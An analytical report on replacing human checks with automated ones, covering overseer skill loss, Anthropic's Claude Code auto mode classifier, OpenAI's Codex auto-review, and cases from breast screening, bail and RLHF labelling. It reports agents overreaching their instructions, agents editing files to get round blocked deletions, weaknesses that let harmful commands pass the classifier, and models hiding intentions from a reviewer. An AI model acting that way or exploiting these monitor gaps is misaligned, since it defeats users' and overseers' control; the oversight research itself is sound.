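The effects described so far can appear within an hour, but a reviewer's skills can also weaken more slowly from lack of practice. In her 1983 argument about control rooms and cockpits, Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for taking over when it fails. A pilot who rarely flies by hand must do so when the autopilot fails, perhaps in bad weather and with little time to work out what went wrong.

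The best-known recent evidence that AI can have this effect is a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

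The doctors were experienced, and a fall of six percentage points could matter to patients. But nobody assigned patients or doctors to AI at random. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may have become less attentive when the AI was off rather than less skilled. Testing the same doctors on the same recordings, before and after months of using AI, would separate these explanations better.

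People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that junior staff lose the work that would have developed their judgement, and that nobody notices the gap until a new kind of problem comes up. In the invoice example, the current reviewer may recognise a fraud because she spent years processing invoices herself, while a successor who has only approved the planner's proposals may miss it.

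Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes many steps quickly, and the user has to follow and judge them while pursuing her own goal. She copes by approving quickly. As she does less of the work, she loses the knowledge and awareness she needs to judge it.

They add that this could affect how future agents are trained. Suppose developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next version on it. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries over ones that reveal problems. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive.

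The evidence for the parts of this argument varies a lot. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on developers who become "cognitively distant" from the code they must review, and accounts by programmers who find approving an agent's output stultifying. This evidence shows that people oversee agents poorly or unhappily, but not that overseeing agents made them less capable. The evidence for lost skills comes mainly from medicine, chatbots and older kinds of automation. For example, one study found less brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent, and lower connectivity is not itself a measure of lost ability. The training feedback loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

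They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often is compatible with adaptation but doesn't settle the question. Settling it would require giving the same users planted errors over several months and seeing whether they caught more or fewer.

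## What happened when approval of coding agents' actions passed to a classifier?

In 2026 Anthropic had an automated reviewer take over approving coding agents' actions, a human checkpoint that programmers had used all day. It also tested people and the reviewer on the same dangerous commands, which makes this case unusually close to a direct test of replacing one with the other.

The checkpoint was the permission prompt in Claude Code. By default, the agent had to ask the user before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to list or delete files). The agent couldn't proceed without approval, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 post that announced the new system, acknowledges that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

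### Approval fatigue

Many users had already found ways to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any command that starts with "python", which can run any program, including one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

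OpenAI saw the same habit among internal users of its coding agent, Codex. A sizable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python", according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

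People who still see the prompts often don't read them closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so respondents are probably less careful than they say.

Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise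 have explained it, since heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve actions faster.

Anthropic's classifier was therefore replacing a check that many users had already weakened or switched off.

### How auto mode works

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts actions into three groups, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, on the reasoning that the user can review them later in version history. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

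The classifier is a language model. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. It applies more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending data outside the company and disabling security logs.

The classifier also has to determine what the user authorised. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), the classifier should stop it from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

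When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running with nobody to ask, it stops.

Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later releases of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

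Auto mode changed which actions are reviewed, as well as the reviewer. Edits to project files, which the user had to approve under the old default, no longer need anyone's approval. But auto mode also suspends users' own very broad permission rules, so the classifier checks many commands that would otherwise have run unchecked.

### The planted command

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

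The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same set (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
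| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The human check was not quite nominal, since it stopped some of these commands and automatic approval would have stopped none. But a classifier could replace it, at least for commands like these.

People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, some of the decline could be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50. Still, for a developer who answers prompts all day, 5% may be a better estimate of the share stopped than 13.6%.

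### What would a person add to the classifier?

The classifier alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). If the company had kept both reviewers and let either of them block a command, they would have stopped 6 more, for a total of 943 (89.6%), so the person would have added about 0.6 percentage points.

The person adds so little partly because people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. People stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier caught (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If their errors had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the 95% interval for the 5% rate extends only to about 11%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

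Whether 0.6 points is worth having depends on how much reading it takes. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a person would have to read about a million prompts to see 1,053 dangerous commands, and would make six extra catches, or one per 175,500 prompts. At ten seconds per prompt, each extra catch would take nearly 490 hours of reading. People would probably do even worse if dangerous prompts were that rare.

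Most of the classifier's advantage disappears if the user makes the final decision on everything it flags and judges as the testers did. Together, they stop only the 137 commands (13%) that both would have stopped separately. The classifier's warning might make the user more careful, though.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a similar arrangement on people outside the software industry. Participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond what she had asked for. Some participants had to approve or reject each action, while others saw only the ten that a language model had escalated.

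The model escalated all seven unrequested actions, but people then blocked only 53.9% of them, compared with 59.6% when people reviewed every action. Letting the model block actions alone would have stopped all seven, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. Some of the approvals may have been sensible. For example, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind.

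Claude Code avoids most of this problem by sending a block back to the agent first, so the user is never asked about many blocked actions. The user can't approve some kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, without leaving auto mode or running the command herself.

### Is 14% a fair measure of people?

People did much better in other experiments. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of unrequested actions when they reviewed everything. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, even reviewers with a conventional prompt stopped 45% of unsafe requests.

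These experiments used different actions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but there is an obvious reason for the gap. Yan's participants and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, and between 39% and 50% of the requests were bad. With the conventional prompt, the volunteers took a median of 16 seconds over each decision. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding work, and a single bad prompt appeared among dozens of ordinary ones. Their 13.6% therefore reflects what people catch during routine work, which is far less than they can catch when they concentrate but is the relevant measure for choosing a default setting.

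The study may still understate what real users contribute. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and little private knowledge. A developer may know that a folder with a dull name holds the only copy of a customer's data. More importantly, she knows what she meant by a request, and Anthropic's earlier tests suggest that the classifier is weakest at judging what the user meant.

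In those tests, which Anthropic published with the engineering details in March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who was paying attention could easily have corrected that mistake. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they gave people little chance to use their knowledge of what they had consented to.

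Anthropic also designed the study, makes money from Claude Code, and wanted users to accept the new default. These interests are a reason to want replications, although small design choices are unlikely to produce a gap of 75 percentage points. The programmer Simon Willison, who blogged about the results the day after Anthropic published them, accepts that people are bad at handling constant requests for confirmation. He is less convinced that the classifier is good enough, since it missed 11% of the commands, and he would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

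### Harmful actions in real sessions

Anthropic also reviewed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

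This comparison is useful because the users were doing their own work. But flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions get flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

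Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic had recommended auto mode for isolated environments and advised people to review actions themselves on important infrastructure. If users followed that advice, agents in manual sessions had more opportunities to damage a live database. The field data is consistent with the experiment, but I wouldn't put much weight on it alone.

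### False blocks

The planted-command study doesn't give the classifier's false-block rate, because each tester saw only one planted command and all of those were dangerous.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The quick first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, so the second stage removes most of the false alarms. But it also lets through more actions that should be blocked, raising the miss rate on 52 overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Because there were so few of these actions, the 95% interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

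Users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If dangerous commands are rare, nearly all the actions they reject must be harmless, though users may have other good reasons to reject them. So people may be blocking more harmless actions than the classifier does, and missing more of the dangerous ones. A false block by the classifier also causes little disruption, because the agent usually tries another way.

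Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

### Independent tests of the classifier

Outside researchers have found that the classifier does much worse under some conditions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions.

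This was partly because 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. For instance, an agent that couldn't find the command for deleting stored files would edit the file that listed them. Of the actions the classifier checked, it allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same model on the same tasks with no permission checks, which makes the comparison a replacement test against automatic approval. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without checks and 32.8% in auto mode, so on these tasks the classifier was close to a nominal check. They stress that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks where permitted and forbidden targets look alike. They tested a version of the classifier from the spring, and Anthropic has since given it more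 information about its surroundings. They also didn't test people, who might have done badly too.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that human and automated reviewers often can't tell from a command's text what it will do. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. In one of their tests, harmless-looking commands ran tools that deleted or overwrote protected files. With auto mode using an OpenAI model as its classifier, harm still occurred in 62.7% of these tasks.

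Wu, Chen and colleagues then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and showed the same model what had changed before it decided whether to allow the command. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the model wrongly blocked commands in only 2% of matching tasks where the tool was safe. Since the model was the same, the improvement must have come from the added evidence. A person who saw only the text of the command would have had the same trouble as the original classifier.

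### OpenAI's version

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and it must ask before doing anything outside it. In the new mode, a second AI agent answers these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation states that only the reviewer changes, not the sandbox or the approval policy, so OpenAI changed less besides the reviewer than Anthropic did.

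Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached.

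OpenAI's figures show that the reviewer rarely interrupts and often catches planted problems. But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with people on the same dangerous actions, so it's unclear whether the reviewer does better than a person would. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

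An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both products for Anthropic on prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with no permission checks. The models themselves were resisting nearly all of the attacks, so the result is not strong evidence for the classifier. Automatic review made a larger difference in Codex, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with review.

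### Plans and single actions

Auto mode takes the approval of single actions away from users but still lets them review plans, which they reject 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. Users have an advantage in reviewing plans because they know what they want better than any classifier does. Judging a shell command, by contrast, may require them to work out a technical effect that isn't on the screen.

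The reasons developers give for intervening fit this explanation. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Developers who are careful at one checkpoint aren't necessarily careful at another. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were more careful about destructive commands and sensitive files.

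None of this shows that people would catch a dangerous step in a plan. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy and then approve a neater one that deletes her backups. Testing whether people catch such steps would require planting them in plans, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

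## What changed when the human step was replaced in medicine, courts and model training?

The coding-agent study compared people with a classifier on commands that were plainly dangerous. Researchers have made similar comparisons in medicine, criminal justice and model training, where the right answer is much harder to establish. It can take two years to learn that a radiologist missed a tumour, and nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Most of these studies also replaced only part of what people did, so the results depend on which part.

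### One radiologist instead of two

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. In Sweden, either of them can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists are scarce and nearly all scans are normal, so hospitals want to know whether they need both readings.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden, half to standard double reading of their mammograms and half to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, but nearly all the others, about 92% of the total, went to only one.

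The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the scan before turning the marks on, which should limit anchoring. The AI replaced the second reading for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every scan, and people made every decision to recall.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
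|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

An **interval cancer** is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, so its upper end is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. Lund University's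 *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the data are also compatible with a small increase.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Some were presumably caught early, which is the purpose of screening, and others might never have caused harm. The results from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring on this point because the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones, and the AI group had no more of the low-grade, non-invasive tumours that are most likely to be harmless.

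The same issue affects the trial's sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, which was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Each extra cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helped the woman.

MASAI shows that hospitals could replace most second readings without a large increase in interval cancers. But the AI also helped the radiologist who remained, so the trial doesn't show how one radiologist would have done if the AI had only chosen which scans got a second reading.

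The radiologists didn't simply accept the AI's warnings. The AI marked 655 scans as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that people should keep the final decision. The recall rate alone shows that the radiologists changed the outcome, but not that they were right to. The interval cancer results make it unlikely that they were dismissing large numbers of real tumours.

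### What did radiologists add to the AI?

A larger German study, PRAIM, gives more detail about what happened when radiologists and an AI disagreed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and any scan that either found suspicious went to a consensus conference. The AI tagged scans that looked clearly normal. If a radiologist passed a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again.

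Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women with AI support (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). These figures are less reliable than MASAI's because the 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan. They tended to use it for scans it had tagged as normal, so Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for that and for differences between readers.

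The disagreements within the AI group are more informative for our question. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Type of disagreement | Women recalled | Cancers found | Needless recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist passed the scan, then accepted the AI's alert | 541 | 204 | 1.7 |
| AI tagged the scan normal, but radiologists recalled the woman | 1,905 | 20 | 94 |

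The second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alerts, but the difference is still very large. Those 20 cancers came from nearly 155,000 scans that the AI had tagged as normal. Reading each of these scans once, at an average of 39 seconds, takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer, and German radiologists read them twice.

The tag itself may have made radiologists less watchful. In the control group, where the AI had processed the scans but nobody saw its results, radiologists found 25 cancers among about 107,000 scans that it had classified as normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when they could see the tag. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomized, so this is only a hint, but it is consistent with automation bias.

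Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, which made up 57% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, almost the same as the actual gain of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Human reading of these scans was therefore close to a nominal check for missed cancers, and it caused many needless recalls.

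### Scans that no radiologist reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that compared two ways of reading scans from the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI alone passed the low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had the standard reading, which could catch cancers that the AI wrongly passed.

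In Spain, the partly automated method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it raised recalls by 14.8%, more than the researchers had been prepared to accept. A similar arrangement lowered recalls in the German calculation. The Spanish increase occurred with ordinary digital mammograms, while recalls stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

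The effects of using AI in breast cancer screening vary between studies. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that the cancer detection rate with AI was, on average, 1.01 times the rate with standard double reading. The increase in detection in the MASAI trial was unusual among studies that used AI to sort scans by risk. In those studies, recalls fell by an average of 11%. When AI acted as an independent reader, its effect on recalls ranged from a 20% decrease to a 90% increase.

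Part of the reason is the rule for combining two opinions. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each wrongly flag 4% of healthy women, but rarely the same ones. If a flag from either is enough for a recall, nearly 8% of healthy women come back for tests. If a recall requires both flags, almost no healthy women come back, but the clinic also misses every cancer that only one of them flagged. A consensus meeting avoids both extremes by having people review the disagreements. A hospital that replaces a reader and keeps the meeting therefore changes much less than one that replaces both.

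Automated readers also create new work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on about 116,000 past British mammograms. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32%. But when the researchers connected it to 12 working clinics, they had to reset its threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones.

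In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, a study at a Scottish screening service, the AI helped find 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine screening. But 10.4% of the examinations sent to it met its exclusion criteria, and a software error kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it. A clinic that dismisses its second readers needs another plan for these women.

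According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the first of 30 sites in Britain has started recruiting for a much larger trial, of nearly 700,000 women. It will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most scans, and a specialist will still see every scan.

### A judge, a risk score, or both

Screening programmes eventually learn about most missed cancers. Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because of the selective labels problem, which the randomised trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues was designed to avoid. The trial's interim data cover 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half, the judge saw a recommendation for or against cash bail, based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from the person's age and criminal record.

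| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Cases where the judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cases where the two disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it a little more often, but hardly changed how often the judge required cash bail. It also didn't significantly change how often the judge was wrong, whether judged by failures to appear in court, new crimes or new violent crimes.

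No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds showing that the score alone would have been less accurate than the judge on failure to appear and on violent crime. Its main error was requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Only about 5% of the people in the data were involved in a new violent crime, so a rule that requires cash bail from more than a third of everyone in the data will inevitably affect many harmless people. They also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge.

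The judge in Dane County was therefore a real check that this score could not replace. The people who benefited most from having a judge were those who would have had to pay bail unnecessarily if decisions had followed the score alone. But that conclusion about the judge assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad. Somebody who cares much more about preventing crime than about avoiding unnecessary bail might prefer the harsher system of following the score alone.

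Other research reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated its use in place of the judges. The model could have cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk people with a minor charge often went free.

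Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and even this model did better than the judges. It applies the judges' usual policy to every case, without the variation caused by bad moods and distracting details. Much of what judges add in individual cases must therefore be noise.

These studies disagree partly because they replaced the judge with different kinds of algorithm. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system that a person could calculate on paper, while Kleinberg and colleagues' model could pick up complicated patterns. The studies also differed in place and method. Both results for the algorithm acting alone are estimates, because neither algorithm decided real cases by itself.

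### Whose overrides help?

An average over many judges can hide large differences between them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compared judges' results when they overrode a risk score with the results the score would have achieved. In these cases, 90% of judges did worse than the score, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

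The judges who did well seem to have used relevant information that the score left out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did badly were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, so extra information is not enough to make an override useful. These explanations are tentative, and the sample contained only 62 judges.

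Overrides can also be unfair. When Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from it correlated with race and gave Black defendants longer sentences. Always following the score would have led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending, but judges paid less attention to it over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts doesn't support fears that judges will defer to algorithms. If a court adopts a good algorithm, the greater risk may be that judges ignore it.

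In another study in the review, Rambachan used the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where those errors occur gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Replacing all human decisions had ambiguous results, which depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

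### Who labels the training data?

In model training, a person's choices affect the system before anybody uses it. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score r. They usually fit the scores so that:

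probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores one point more than response B, for example, people are expected to prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Data labellers' judgments train a reward model, which then scores vast numbers of responses that nobody reads. The labellers never approve anything the finished model writes. One careless label has almost no effect, but if labellers consistently prefer longer answers, the model will learn to write longer answers for everyone.

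In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested using a language model instead of people to choose between responses. In their paper *RLAIF*, they trained one model with human labels and another with AI labels, then asked people to judge the results. On summaries, people preferred the model trained with human labels to the starting model 73% of the time, and the one trained with AI labels 71% of the time. When people compared the two trained models directly, each won half the time. The results for helpful conversation were similar. In a harmlessness test, 88% of responses from the model trained with AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the starting model.

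Little besides the labeller changed in this test, and the human labeller proved replaceable for these tasks. The models were weak by current standards, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest.

People still had a role in the experiment. The AI labeller had learned from human writing and followed the researchers' written instructions about what makes a good response, and people judged the final results. Anthropic's 2022 "constitutional AI" method relied even more openly on written rules. People wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to decide which of two responses was less harmful, while human labels still taught the model to be helpful. In both cases, people moved from judging examples to writing rules, much as Baum and colleagues propose for the oversight of agents.

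Work from 2025 suggests that developers need human labels for some examples much more than for others. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues collected labels from people and a language model for 10,000 pairs of responses, then trained a program to predict which pairs would benefit from a human label. Reward models trained on the mixture did better than those trained only on human or only on AI labels. Human labels tended to help when a prompt raised a moderate safety concern or the user's intention was moderately complex. In *RLTHF*, Xu and colleagues had people correct the examples that an AI had probably mislabelled, and matched the results of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work.

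For some tasks, developers need no preference labels. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model on mathematics, for example, a program checked the final answers. Questions of taste or values can't be checked this way. If the aim is to find out what people want, their answers are the standard, and an AI labeller can only predict them. Its predictions may be accurate for a long time and then fail when people change their minds. They may also be wrong for groups whose preferences were rare in its training data.

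### When is a combination better than either alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

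Adding people to the AI raised accuracy in one of the paper's examples and lowered it in another. In identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%.

A little arithmetic shows why. On a yes-or-no question, if the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that the person makes the final decision and keeps any answer they agree on. Then:

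accuracy together = share where both are right + (share where they disagree × how often she picks the right side)

The AI's accuracy on its own follows the same formula, except that the last term is how often the AI is right when the two disagree. So adding the person improves accuracy only if, in those disagreements, her final choice is right more often than the AI's answer.

If the errors in the hotel experiment were independent, people and the AI disagreed on about 48% of the reviews, and the AI was right in 69% of those cases. To improve on the AI's accuracy, people had to resolve more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. The combined accuracy of 69% across all reviews implies that they resolved only about 60% correctly, which is better than chance but worse than relying on the AI alone.

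The meta-analysis also found losses in decision tasks and more promising results in creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks, so that contrast needs more evidence. Most of the experiments predate the current generation of AI. As AI improves, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

In most of these experiments, including the Dane County trial, a person received the AI's advice and then made the decision. MASAI was one of the few that divided the work in advance, using the AI to select which scans needed two radiologists. That may be one reason for its better result, because the radiologists could spend less time on scans where they had little to add.

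### What separates the cases

Replacing the human step changed little where the pipeline still had something that could do the same job. Swedish women with low-risk scans still had one of their two readers, and an AI that accurately predicts which summaries people prefer will train much the same model as those people would. Replacement helped where people had the relevant facts but used them inconsistently, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, or hardly looked at them, as with the planted commands in the coding study. In Dane County, it would have done harm because the score used less information than the judge and erred heavily towards cash bail.

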